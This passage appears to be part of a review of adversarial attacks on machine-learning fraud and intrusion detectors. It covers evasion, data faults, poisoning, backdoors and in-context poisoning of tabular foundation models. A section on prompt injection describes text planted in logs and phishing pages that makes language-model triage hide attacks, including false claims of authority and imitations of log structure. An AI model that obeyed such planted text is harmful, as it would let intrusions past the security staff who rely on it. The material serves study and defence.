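The forest, which had been the most accurate model, lost the most accuracy under the smallest change. Its accuracy fell to almost exactly 26.9%, the share of harmless flows in the test set. Its average F1 score, weighted by class size, was 0.116, and a model that labelled every flow harmless would score 0.114. The forest therefore probably labelled nearly every flow harmless, although Raj and colleagues say it also failed to recognise harmless traffic.

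Raj and colleagues blame the forest's sharp thresholds, which a tiny change can cross. The choice of features may have mattered as much, because the models' inputs included each flow's identifier and recording time. Researchers who build such datasets usually run each attack at a set time, so a model can score almost perfectly by learning the schedule. If the recording times had a standard deviation of one day, a change of 0.01 standard deviations would move a flow by more than 14 minutes, possibly out of its attack's time slot. A forest that relied on the schedule would therefore be extremely accurate but also very easy to fool.

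The accuracy figures also include harmless flows altered to look malicious, which wouldn't help an intruder. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that their changes would break real packets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accuracy on unaltered traffic can be misleading, but it gives little indication of how many intrusions would get through.

The results differed even more by type of attack. The F1 score for reconnaissance, the scans intruders use to find weak points, fell by up to 78%, while the score for brute-force attacks fell by only 0.04%. Raj and colleagues say the conditions were similar, but they don't name the model or the size of the change to the inputs. The brute-force category contained only one attack, which guessed passwords from a dictionary, so the 0.04% figure may not apply to other kinds of brute-force attack.

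### What an attack cannot give up

This gap may exist because attackers can change more properties of some attacks without defeating their purpose. A scan only has to get a small response from each target, so its speed and order matter little. Someone guessing passwords has to complete many login attempts, each involving an exchange with the server.

| Attack | What it must keep | What it can change |
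|---|---|---|
| Scan | A response from each target | Speed and order |
| Password guessing | Many complete login attempts | Speed, if the intruder can wait |
| Flood | Enough total traffic to overload the victim | Details of individual flows |
| Slow denial of service | Connections that stay open while sending little | Some of the timing |
| Web attack | The harmful content of the request | Timing and some of the packet sizes |

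You et al. made a similar list to guide PLAA, but they count high speed as essential to both scanning and password guessing. That seems too strict, since an intruder who has a week can do either slowly.

The attacks in Raj and colleagues' experiment could change any feature and didn't have to preserve the traffic's purpose, so these limits can't have caused the gap directly. The connection may be indirect, because the properties an attack needs are often the ones that make it look different from normal traffic, and a small change doesn't remove them. A single scanning probe, however, can look much like an ordinary failed connection.

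In other experiments, password guessing was sometimes easier to disguise. PLAA's evasion rate was 90% to 97% for password guessing and 88% to 96% for scans. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one common form of password guessing almost never evaded the simplest network, but with most methods it evaded the other two nearly half the time. Password guessing may be hard to hide with tiny changes but easier to hide with larger ones, which take the intruder time. A detector that classifies each flow separately can also miss the total number of attempts, which is the most revealing fact.

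### Faults in the data

NSL-KDD, which Grini and colleagues and You and colleagues both used, is a corrected version of a dataset from a 1999 competition. About three quarters of the original records were duplicates, so models could do well by memorising common ones. *Intrusion Detection with Machine Learning Using Open-Sourced Datasets* (2021) reports the NSL-KDD creators' claim that their version has no redundant records and no overlap between the training and test sets. But its traffic still comes from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force network, which predates most of today's internet services and attacks.

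CIC-IDS2017 is newer and covers five days of traffic, but *Towards a better labeling process for network security datasets* (2023) lists its harmless traffic as synthetic. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, reports duplicated packets and features, inconsistent timestamps, wrong labels and outdated attack tools. The software that turned packets into flows also split some of the traffic incorrectly. If it cuts one connection in two, the leftover part can be labeled as an attack without containing any of it. *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) reports that the software also miscalculated some features and misidentified protocols.

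Researchers have released repaired versions of the dataset, and earlier work cited by Zaro found that the errors substantially change how well detectors appear to perform. Zaro removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels from a repaired version. About 1.7 million flows remained, but only 104 were web attacks, and 32 of those went into the test set. Each missed web attack therefore lowers a detector's recall for this class by about three percentage points.

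Results on CIC-IDS2017 are also hard to compare because researchers prepare the data differently. *Towards Reproducible Network Traffic Analysis* (2022) compared the number of flows in each class across published studies and found no two that matched.

### Why laboratory accuracy does not travel

Even a dataset without errors would describe only one network. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that intrusion detection is unusually hard for machine learning. Learning systems are better at recognising what they have seen before than at finding new things, and normal traffic varies enormously between networks and from hour to hour. Good public data are scarce because real traffic contains private information.

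A laboratory dataset can hide these difficulties. If all the attacks come from a few machines running the same tools, a model can learn to recognise the machines or the tools. It will do just as well on test flows from the same recording, because they contain the same clues. On another network those clues are missing, and the model may mistake harmless software it has never seen for an attack.

Later tests support this. In *On the Cross-Dataset Generalization of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024) found that models scored almost perfectly when the training and test flows came from the same dataset, but most did about as well as chance on a different dataset. Chernikova and Oprea saw a milder version of this problem on a single campus, where they trained on two recordings of a botnet and tested on a third. Their best model using single connections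 reached an F1 score of 0.70, while the best using one-minute summaries reached 0.97.

This weakness affects attackers as well as defenders. A surrogate trained on one network's traffic may not behave much like a detector trained on another's, so attacks that transfer between two halves of a dataset could transfer much less well between two companies. But if a detector performs no better than chance on a company's own traffic, an intruder may not need to disguise malicious traffic at all.

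## Are deep networks more brittle than the alternatives?

Replacing a neural network with an older kind of model does not reliably make a detector harder to evade, and the earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which kind is safer. In FRAUD-RLA, a random forest withstood the simulated card thief far better than a neural network did. But in the tests by Raj and colleagues, a random forest's accuracy collapsed under a change so small that two neural networks kept most of theirs.

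### Why gradient attacks fail on trees

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to a payment, such as whether the amount is above €200, and each route through the tests ends in a number. A random forest averages many trees that have learned from different random samples of the data. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors that the earlier ones made. The score of a boosted model is the sum of the numbers from its trees:

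f(x) = T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T_K(x)

Zeng and colleagues tested XGBoost, a popular program for building boosted trees, because these models remain a common choice for fraud detection. Boosted trees work very well on tables, and neural networks designed for tables do not consistently beat them. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) adds that the networks need far more data and computing power.

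Gradient attacks need tiny changes in the features to alter the score, but with trees, a tiny change usually alters nothing. Take a model with three trees of one test each, which flags a payment if the total is above zero:

| Test | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above €200? | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| Is the amount above €203? | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Is it before 6 a.m.? | +0.3 | −0.3 |

The trees give a €205 payment at 5 a.m. a score of 1.2. The score is the same at €204.99, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show an attacker whether to raise or lower the amount. But at €199 the score is −0.2 and the payment goes through, so a zero gradient doesn't make a model robust. An attacker can find the €6 change by trying different amounts or by attacking a neural network that imitates the trees. An attacker with a copy of the model can also work backwards from the tests in the trees.

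### The smallest change that fools a tree model

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2015) gave an exact method for finding the smallest change to an input that moves a tree ensemble's total score across the threshold. The method represents each test in the trees by a variable that is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Some rules keep the answers consistent, so that an amount above €203 is also above €200, and another requires the total score to cross the threshold. Optimisation software then searches for the smallest change that satisfies every rule. The search could take impossibly long in the worst case, but it worked on ordinary models, including one with 1,000 trees.

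They compared seven models that distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s, using 100 images that all seven classified correctly. The boosted trees and the random forest could be fooled with the smallest changes under all four measures of size, which included the number of altered pixels and the largest change to any one pixel. Yet both models were at least as accurate as the neural network on ordinary images, with error rates of 0.25% for the boosted trees, 0.20% for the random forest and 0.25% for the neural network.

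Deep networks are therefore not the only brittle models. The result also fits poorly with Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that networks are brittle because they behave almost linearly, since a tree's output changes in jumps. The result is weaker evidence that trees are more brittle than networks, because the software found the true smallest change for the trees, while the gradient search used on the neural network may have missed smaller ones. Every pixel can also change independently, unlike the features of a payment.

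Kantchelian and colleagues then trained boosted trees on images with up to 28 altered pixels. The new model was harder to fool by altering a few pixels but easier to fool under the other three measures.

### XGBoost and a neural network on financial data

FraudBench compares the two kinds of model using Square Attack, which needs no gradients. The attack tries random changes to a record and keeps those that move the model's score in the attacker's favour. Zeng and colleagues let each feature change by at most 0.1, and the table shows the PR-AUC after the attack. The filtered columns exclude altered records that break the data's rules.

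| Dataset | Random ranking | Neural network | XGBoost | Neural network, filtered | XGBoost, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.035 | 0.109 | 0.037 | 0.432 | 0.548 |
| Lending Club | 0.200 | 0.121 | 0.179 | 0.305 | 0.360 |
| Sparkov | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.109 | 0.625 | 0.678 |
| 2013 card payments | 0.0017 | 0.651 | 0.774 | 0.651 | 0.774 |

Under attack on IEEE-CIS, XGBoost ranked payments about as well as chance, and the neural network did somewhat better. XGBoost did better on Lending Club, but that lead means little because both models ranked loans worse than chance. XGBoost's clearest advantage was on Sparkov.

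In a comparison that also includes an ensemble of several models, filtering moves XGBoost from last place to first on IEEE-CIS and moves the ensemble into first place on Lending Club. But as in the gradient tests, the neural network's filtered scores on the first three datasets almost equal its scores without an attack, so the filtered ranking mostly reflects which model is better at ordinary detection.

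On the card payments, XGBoost kept a PR-AUC of 0.774 under Square Attack but only 0.002, or roughly chance, under HopSkipJump, which uses the model's labels instead of its scores. The gap may reflect larger changes to the inputs rather than a severe weakness that Square Attack missed, because Zeng and colleagues state no size limit for HopSkipJump. That attack normally starts from an input that already fools the model and moves it towards the original, so without a limit it can return very large changes.

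The card test set also contains only about ten frauds, and XGBoost's score under Square Attack had a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs. Zeng and colleagues tried both attacks on two other datasets and got similar results from each (0.037 and 0.060 on IEEE-CIS, 0.179 and 0.185 on Lending Club). Until someone runs both attacks on the card data with the same limit, the gap between 0.774 and 0.002 is not evidence that XGBoost is either robust or brittle.

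### Nine models under one attack

Djilani and colleagues compared nine models more evenly, giving the attacker full knowledge of each model and the same budget against all of them. The attack starts with gradients, then switches to an evolutionary search, which repeatedly alters records and keeps the best. The altered records must follow each dataset's rules. The table shows the recall of seven of the models before and after the attack, on loan applications and on web addresses that might be phishing sites. The last two models classify new rows by comparing them with labelled examples.

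| Model | Kind | Loans | Phishing addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | Neural network | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% |
| RLN | Neural network | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% |
| TabNet | Neural network | 67.5% → 0.3% | 93.4% → 9.1% |
| Random forest | Trees | 64.6% → 27.5% | 95.9% → 48.3% |
| XGBoost | Trees | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% |
| TabPFNv2 | Foundation model | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% |
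| TabICL | Foundation model | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% |

On both datasets, the most robust and least robust models were neural networks. The most robust, STG, learns to switch off inputs that add little, which may leave an attacker fewer features to exploit, but Djilani and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The trees probably look safer here than they were, because they have no gradients and only the search part of the attack could run on them. When Djilani and colleagues gave the random forest altered loans designed to fool another neural network, VIME, its recall fell to 6.5%, compared with 27.5% under the direct attack. The same loans reduced XGBoost's recall to 10.2%, almost the same as under the direct attack. An attacker can therefore use a neural network's gradients to create inputs that also fool trees.

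Nassiri did something similar with network traffic, training a small neural network to imitate each target model's probabilities. On N-BaIoT, a dataset of traffic from connected devices, attacks that changed each feature by up to half a standard deviation altered 65% of XGBoost's correct predictions. Random changes within the same limit altered 26%. Some of XGBoost's failures therefore came from a general sensitivity to changed inputs, and without the random comparison all of them would have been attributed to the attack.

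### Models that classify from examples

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models. Their developers train them once, mostly on artificial tables. To label a new row, a user gives the model a set of labelled rows, called the context. A bank could use such a model without training it on its own payments, but anyone who can add or change rows in the context can influence the next prediction.

*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) tested the simplest version of this attack on 30 public datasets. The attacker picks one row and adds an exact copy of it to the context with the wrong label. In contexts of up to 2,400 rows, a single copy reversed 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies reversed 94% and 97%. Performance on other rows hardly changed, so a bank that monitored only overall accuracy would miss the attack.

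Alparslan also trained older models on the same data. One false copy reversed 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions and 52% of those made by CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. It reversed only 1.8% for logistic regression, which was also the least accurate model on clean data. Several kinds of model that give great weight to very similar examples therefore share this weakness. With a foundation model, though, the false copy works immediately because the bank doesn't have to retrain anything, and the attacker can delete it afterwards.

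If a bank used recent payments as the context, an undetected fraud could count as a legitimate example until the cardholder complained, which might help the thief repeat it. But a second payment would rarely be an exact copy, because the card's history would have changed, and Alparslan did not test near copies.

Nassiri used a hidden signal instead of a copy. The attacker changed 10 of 2,000 context rows, setting chosen features to an extreme value and labelling the rows harmless. When malicious flows carried the same values, both foundation models labelled at least 96% of them harmless on two network traffic datasets. An attacker who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context had no consistent effect, even when choosing 20% of the context rows. Nassiri trained XGBoost on clean data, so its immunity to the hidden signal doesn't show that trees resist this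 kind of attack.

The extreme value was ten standard deviations from the mean, and Nassiri did not check whether real traffic could contain it. A simple filter for unusual values might catch it. Alparslan proposes a similarly simple check for exact duplicates, which found every false copy in the tests. It also flagged about 2% of ordinary rows, which would mean about 20,000 false alarms for every million ordinary payments.

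Djilani and colleagues defend the model by changing its context and leaving its weights alone. They replace some of the context's rows with versions altered to fool the model, keep the correct labels, and repeat the process as the context changes. On the loan data, this raised recall under attack from 9.0% to 41.2% for TabPFNv2 and from 10.2% to 39.6% for TabICL, with little effect on performance without an attack. Retraining the weights on altered rows helped much less.

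These gains depend on preparing the context with the same strong attack that the test uses. When Djilani and colleagues prepared it with only the gradient part of that attack, TabPFNv2's recall under the full attack was 14.7%. They also assumed that nobody could tamper with the context, so the defence does not stop Alparslan's attacker.

### Text aimed at the model

Security teams also use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to sort alerts and summarise logs. Many log entries contain text an intruder chose, such as a web address or an attempted username. In an attack called prompt injection, the intruder plants text there that the model may treat as an instruction or a trustworthy comment.

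Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often this works. They added four kinds of text to artificial records of attacks, then asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024, to label each record, summarise it or recommend a response. The table shows how often the planted text hid the attack in the labelling and summary tasks, with no defence and with the model restricted to a few fixed answers.

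| Planted text | Labels, no defence | Labels, fixed answers | Summaries, no defence | Summaries, fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |
| A false claim of authority | 68% | 33% | 49% | 24% |
| An imitation of the log's own structure | 17% | 16% | 96% | 38% |
| An order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 120 malicious records. Pandey and Bhujang give no error rate for the same records without planted text, but two kinds of planted text caused no wrong labels, so ordinary mistakes probably account for little of the 68%. Most of the affected summaries left the attack out or played it down without calling it harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would miss them.

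Restricting the model to fixed answers limits what it can write but not what influences its choice. Marking the log fields as untrusted data worked better against text that falsely claimed authority, cutting wrong labels to 15%. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with fixed answers.

Other models differ widely in how vulnerable they are. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one planted instruction succeeded 12.3% of the time against Grok-3, 4.2% against GPT-4o and 1.3% against Claude Sonnet 4. The instruction was blunt, a kind that also did badly in Pandey and Bhujang's tests, so these rates are weak evidence of how well subtler text would work.

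Attackers have even more freedom with phishing sites, because they write the whole page. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) hid text where a visitor wouldn't notice it but a language model would process it. Some of the text presented the site as harmless, and some was meant to make the model refuse to answer or produce output that the rest of the detection software could not use. The attacks worked on real phishing sites and against state-of-the-art models. Koide and colleagues made the attacks less successful by marking page content as untrusted, checking the site's address against a list of genuine addresses and rejecting malformed answers.

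Attackers can also mislead a language model with false information that contains no instructions. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large company's computer systems and had language models decide which alerts to close. The models closed 90% of the false alarms they received, but also closed the alerts for 31% to 44% of the attacks. When the attacker wrote a plausible cover story into the records, the models missed more attacks. Marking text as untrusted helps less here, because the model has to consider the records, including the cover story, as evidence.

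Canale therefore added fixed rules that sent the highest-risk alerts straight to staff. In three simulations with Gemini 4, 80% of detected attacks reached staff regardless of the model's output, and an attacker who adapted to the system tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. Seven is a very small sample, since an attacker with a one-in-four chance of success on each attempt would still fail all seven times about 13% of the time. The whole system caught 61% of attacks, with 5.8 false alarms a day.

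Changes of wording can fool conventional text classifiers, even though these classifiers don't follow instructions. In *Talking Like a Phisher* (2025), GPT-4o reworded transcripts of scam phone calls without changing their meaning, and the classifiers no longer recognised them as scams.

### Is the fault in the model or in the features?

Deep networks do have one disadvantage of their own, because attackers can use their gradients to easily find input changes that fool them. This matters most when an attacker has the model or can build a good imitation. It is less important as a reason to choose trees, since changes found on a network can fool trees too. Language models can also obey instructions planted in their input, but the small networks that score payments or network flows don't have this weakness.

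Every family of learned classifier tested here is sensitive to small changes, though to very different degrees. The forest and the network in FRAUD-RLA used the same features and faced the same attacker, so the large gap between them must come from the models or their training. The gap between STG and TabNet, both deep networks, is just as striking.

Some evasion would succeed even against a model that estimated past risk perfectly. Suppose 5% of past payments for gift cards were fraudulent, compared with 0.1% of payments at supermarkets. Any accurate model will give gift cards a higher fraud score, and a thief who can resell groceries can lower the score by buying from a supermarket instead. Replacing the model with another accurate one would not help. The bank would need information that the thief cannot change so easily, such as whether the cardholder has ever used that supermarket.

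## What if the attacker can influence the training data?

Operators retrain a detector on recent payments or traffic to keep up with changes in customers and networks, and some of that data comes from the people the detector is meant to catch. In a poisoning attack, an attacker uses this data to make the next version of the model miss something. The attacker may not have to break into a database, because sending traffic or making payments can be enough.

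Some intrusion detectors learn what is normal from live traffic and assume that whatever they don't flag is harmless. Fraud models learn from investigations, which cover only some payments, and from chargebacks, which can arrive weeks after the payment. A bank whose staff decide when to update the model can inspect the new data first, but it can't correct a label that nobody yet knows is wrong.

### Shifting the average

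Suppose a detector monitors the size of uploads from a company's computers. The average is 100 MB, and the detector flags any upload more than 50 MB away from it. After each upload that it doesn't flag, it updates the average:

new average = old average + (upload − old average) / n

The update rate is 1/n. An intruder who wants to send 200 MB files without triggering an alert has to raise the average to 150 MB. If n is 1,000, an upload of 150 MB raises the average by 0.05 MB, so the next one can be 150.05 MB. The table shows how many such uploads the intruder needs if nobody else uploads anything.

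| Rise in the average | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | Average of all uploads so far, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 MB | 500 | 5,000 | about 650 |
| 50 MB | 1,000 | 10,000 | about 1,720 |
| 150 MB | 3,000 | 30,000 | about 19,090 |

The last column grows exponentially because each new upload counts for less than the one before. But a detector that never discards old data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data.

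Other people's uploads limit the intruder further. If the intruder makes 10% of the uploads, the other 90% keep pulling the average back towards 100 MB. The two effects balance when 0.1 × 50 = 0.9 × the rise, which gives a rise of about 5.6 MB. The intruder can therefore never get much more than 155.6 MB past the detector. With a slower update rate, the intruder takes longer to reach the same limit. To send 200 MB files, the intruder would have to make half of all uploads.

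Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved these results for detectors with any number of features, assuming an attacker who knows the current model exactly. If *v* is the attacker's share of the traffic and *r* is the distance at which the detector raises an alert, the average can move by at most

r × v / (1 − v).

They also tested 20 types of attack on a detector trained on real web requests. They calculated that the attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the type. When they simulated one attack predicted to need 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%. These shares are well below the 50% in the upload example because the attacks already looked fairly normal. Even the most unusual attack was only about 0.18*r* beyond the alert boundary.

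The formula assumes the detector keeps learning from all the harmless traffic. If the average moves so far that the detector starts to flag ordinary uploads, those uploads no longer pull the average back, and the attacker's share of the accepted data rises.

### Poisoning a backbone network

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) gave an early demonstration using traffic from Abilene, a US research network. The detector they attacked learns how traffic volumes on the network's links usually vary together, then flags volumes that don't fit these patterns. An attacker who plans to flood a victim with traffic first sends extra traffic along the same route, in uneven amounts, during the week when the detector collects its training data. The detector then learns to treat large swings on that route as normal.

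Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of floods. An attacker who poisoned the training data by raising average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the miss rate to 28%, while seeing only the traffic on the link where their own traffic entered the network. With the same increase in traffic, an attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the miss rate to 38%, but Rubinstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have this knowledge.

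Each week, the detector's operators discard any traffic it flags and retrain it on the rest. An attacker can get around this by adding a little extra traffic at first and more every week, so that each poisoned model accepts slightly more than the last. When traffic on the affected links grew by 5% a week, filtering removed only about 5% of the extra traffic, and after three weeks the detector missed half of all floods.

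The evidence for this gradual attack is weaker because it comes from simulated traffic. Rubinstein and colleagues had six months of real data, but the traffic changed so much that the detector did not work consistently from one week to the next, even without an attacker.

### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor is a pattern that an attacker plants in the training data so that the finished model labels anything containing it as harmless. The model otherwise works almost normally. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who cannot change any labels. The attacker adds a particular series of connections to harmless traffic, which the defender correctly labels as harmless. The model learns to associate those connections with harmless traffic, and the attacker later adds them to malicious traffic so that the model will label it as harmless too.

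The main test used recorded traffic from a botnet on a university network. The attacker used a small labelled sample of similar traffic to choose which features the pattern should affect. On average, this worked at least as well as querying the target model, so the attacker did not need access to the model.

Poisoning 0.1% of the training examples let the backdoor hide up to 70% of the malicious examples that a boosted-tree model trained on clean data had caught. Poisoning 1% let it hide 95%. The neural network was generally harder to poison. Changing how the data was prepared made more difference. When another network first compressed each block of 100 connections into a few features, poisoning 1% of the data hid only 6.6% of malicious examples, and poisoning 10% hid 63.4%.

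An attacker could poison 0.1% of the data within hours. Each training example in the main test summarised one computer's traffic on one port over 30 seconds. In a training set of a million examples, 0.1% is 1,000, which one computer could produce in a little over eight hours. But the defender must believe that this computer is harmless, so the attacker must already have an undetected foothold or a machine that legitimately supplies training data. Severi and colleagues also warn that one of their methods could generate connections that are impossible on a real network.

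Attackers who can write false labels may need to poison even less of the data. In the 2026 experiments on tabular foundation models, Alparslan's attack often needed only one false row among as many as 2,400, and Nassiri's hidden signal needed 0.5% of the rows. Nassiri's attacker had no consistent effect when limited to choosing among genuine, correctly labelled rows. Severi's attacker couldn't change labels either but could create new traffic, which seems to matter more than being able to falsify labels.

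### When missed fraud becomes training data

Fraud can corrupt a bank's training data even if nobody intends it to. If the detector misses a fraud and the cardholder doesn't dispute it before the bank retrains, the payment may enter the next training set labeled as legitimate.

Suppose 100 frauds of a new kind closely resemble 100 genuine payments. By the day of retraining, investigators have found 10 of the frauds and cardholders have disputed another 30. The other 60 are labeled legitimate. Half of these 200 payments are fraudulent, but only 20% are labeled as fraud in the training data. If the bank flags payments with an estimated fraud risk above 30%, the new model will let frauds of this kind through, but a model trained on the correct labels would flag them.

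The error can then reinforce itself, because investigators mostly look at payments the model flags and will now find fewer of these frauds. If they find none the following month and cardholders again dispute only 30, the apparent fraud rate falls to 15%. Small frauds are especially likely to stay mislabelled because cardholders can easily overlook them.

A bank could leave the last two months of payments out of the training data to give chargebacks time to arrive, but then the model would learn nothing from the newest frauds. If the bank added back only the known frauds from those months, the model would overestimate the risk of genuine payments that resembled them. The bank may also never find out whether a payment it blocked was genuine, which leaves another gap in the data.

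### Who is exposed to poisoning?

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have little reason to worry about poisoning. They rate it "unrealistic" when the attacker has limited knowledge of the model and "impractical" when the attacker knows everything. An attacker who has to change a lot of data could probably do more harm by easier means, and the company can check who labels its data or return to an older copy.

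These ratings are Raff and colleagues' own judgments about an average company, with exceptions for banks and governments, which face persistent or well-funded attackers. Their argument is convincing for a company whose own staff collect and label the data, but much weaker for a system designed to train on outsiders' input. One such system, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, learned from live Twitter messages without human approval until users taught it to produce racist ones. Raff and colleagues exclude Tay from their case studies because people did this by hand, but that also shows how little skill such an attack can require.

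An intrusion detector that updates itself from live traffic is exposed in the same way, but the number of requests an attacker has to send depends on how busy the site is. To supply 5.5% of the requests to a website that otherwise receives 10,000 a day, an attacker has to send about 580 a day. For a site that otherwise receives 100 million a day, the attacker has to send about 5.8 million.

The large number of payments also protects banks. Lunghi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that even many fraudsters working together would struggle to make enough payments to affect a model's training. In the 2013 card data, where 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, an attacker poisoning 0.1% of all payments would need well over half as many payments as there were frauds. This is a good reason to doubt that fraudsters could change the model's behaviour in general. But 60 wrong labels were enough in the example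 of the new kind of fraud, because few other payments looked similar. If the bank had ten million payments, those 60 would be 0.0006% of them.

### Protecting the training data

Raff and colleagues suggest digitally signing each training example together with its label, so that the signature no longer matches if somebody later changes either one. They report no tests of the idea. Signing also can't help if the data were already misleading when they arrived. Severi's poisoned traffic and an undetected fraud labelled as legitimate would both receive valid signatures. A record of where each example came from is still useful, because a defender who discovers an infected computer can remove everything it contributed.

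Before using a new model, a defender can also test it on examples that outsiders could not have influenced. This works best when poisoning damages the model's general accuracy. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) added 101 messages to 10,000 training messages and made a spam filter reject so much legitimate mail that it was unusable. Nelson's proposed defence discards training messages that make the filter less accurate on messages with known labels. Backdoors are harder to find this way. The backdoors in Severi and colleagues' main test lowered the F1 score on clean data by less than 0.04 on average, which a team might mistake for ordinary variation.

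For fraud, the trusted examples have to include payments that the model did not flag. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of a model's predictions. This would interrupt the cycle in which training on missed frauds makes the model miss more, but it takes a lot of work. At a fraud rate of 0.17%, 10,000 random payments contain about 17 frauds, and checking them all at five minutes each takes more than 800 hours.

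A defender can stop a gradual shift by monitoring false alarms. Kloft and Laskov propose storing new traffic, perhaps for 24 hours, and measuring the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. If the rate exceeds a limit, the system returns to a safe earlier version and temporarily stops updating. In their tests, 0.5% was a reasonable limit. For an attacker with 10% of the traffic, allowing this many false alarms raises the maximum shift only from 0.111*r* to 0.117*r*. An attacker could trigger the limit on purpose, but this would only pause the detector's updates.

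Robust statistics, such as the median, reduce the influence of extreme values. For example, five uploads of 90, 95, 100, 105 and 1,000 MB have a mean of 278 MB but a median of 100 MB. Rubinstein and colleagues rebuilt their network detector to use measures based on the median. Nelson reports that when poisoning added 10% to the traffic, the original detector became much worse and the new one only slightly worse. Without poisoning, the two performed about equally well.

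This defence is less promising against backdoors, because the poisoned examples may not be extreme. Severi and colleagues trained a standard anomaly detector on clean data and used it to look for their poisoned examples, but its PR-AUC never exceeded 0.099. They warn that aggressive filtering can also remove many harmless examples.

If poisoned data reaches the model, the defender can restore an earlier model and earlier data, but only if clean copies still exist. After three weeks of the gradual attack on the backbone network, last week's model would already be poisoned, so the defender would need copies at least a month old. A bank that restores a three-month-old model also loses what later versions learned about new kinds of fraud.

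## Do real criminals attack the models?

Criminals try to get past machine-learning detectors, but in the documented cases they mostly rely on guesswork and old tricks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade detection. Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks in the previous sections.

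### The sceptical case

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that research on attacks has moved away from what attackers do. Their team included staff from Meta and the security company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searching for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

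They then asked a security company for records from its phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to examine web pages. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they found 100 that somebody might have altered to mislead the detector. The rest were unlike anything in the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

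On the 100 suspicious pages, the most common tricks were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring its logo (23) and cropping (20). Some phishers left out the logo or the name. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and they take almost no effort. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that gradients were probably not involved, but they can't rule them out, because they can't tell from an altered page how its maker chose the alteration. When presenting the paper at a conference, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" on their slide about whether real attackers compute gradients.

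The sample also includes only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it leaves out any page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate. The most successful evasion could therefore look different from the partly successful evasion in these 100 pages.

Another case study in the paper, on Facebook's spam defences, helps explain why laboratory attacks are hard to carry out on a real service. The first of four layers looks for automated activity, which stops anyone from sending many queries in a short time. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as posting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content of a post, using the kind of deep network that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer doesn't know which layer was responsible, and the same post can get different responses on different days.

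The third case study is a 2021 contest in which security enthusiasts had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams managed all 70 evasions, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winners, two scientists from Kaspersky, needed the fewest queries but finished on the last of the 42 days. The third-place contestant, who worked alone, used 608 queries and finished on day 12. Researchers often judge an attack by how many queries it needs, which would make the winners almost twice as efficient as this contestant. The winners spent part of the six weeks waiting to see how their rivals did, but a criminal would probably still prefer the faster method.

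Both teams used their knowledge of web pages instead of gradients. This supports the claim that attackers don't need advanced methods, but it offers defenders little reassurance, since the simpler methods beat every detector. The contestants did have an advantage over most criminals, because the detectors gave them a probability after every query.

Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gives an economic reason for the lack of advanced attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote him as saying that calculating an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common trait for defenders to recognise is expensive. Criminals who already have cheaper ways past a detector have little reason to pay for such a tool.

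### What researchers assume and what companies allow

Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% considered only deep learning and 63% used images, while just 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. One in five papers experimented on a real system. Three estimated the price of an attack, and none of them counted the attacker's working time.

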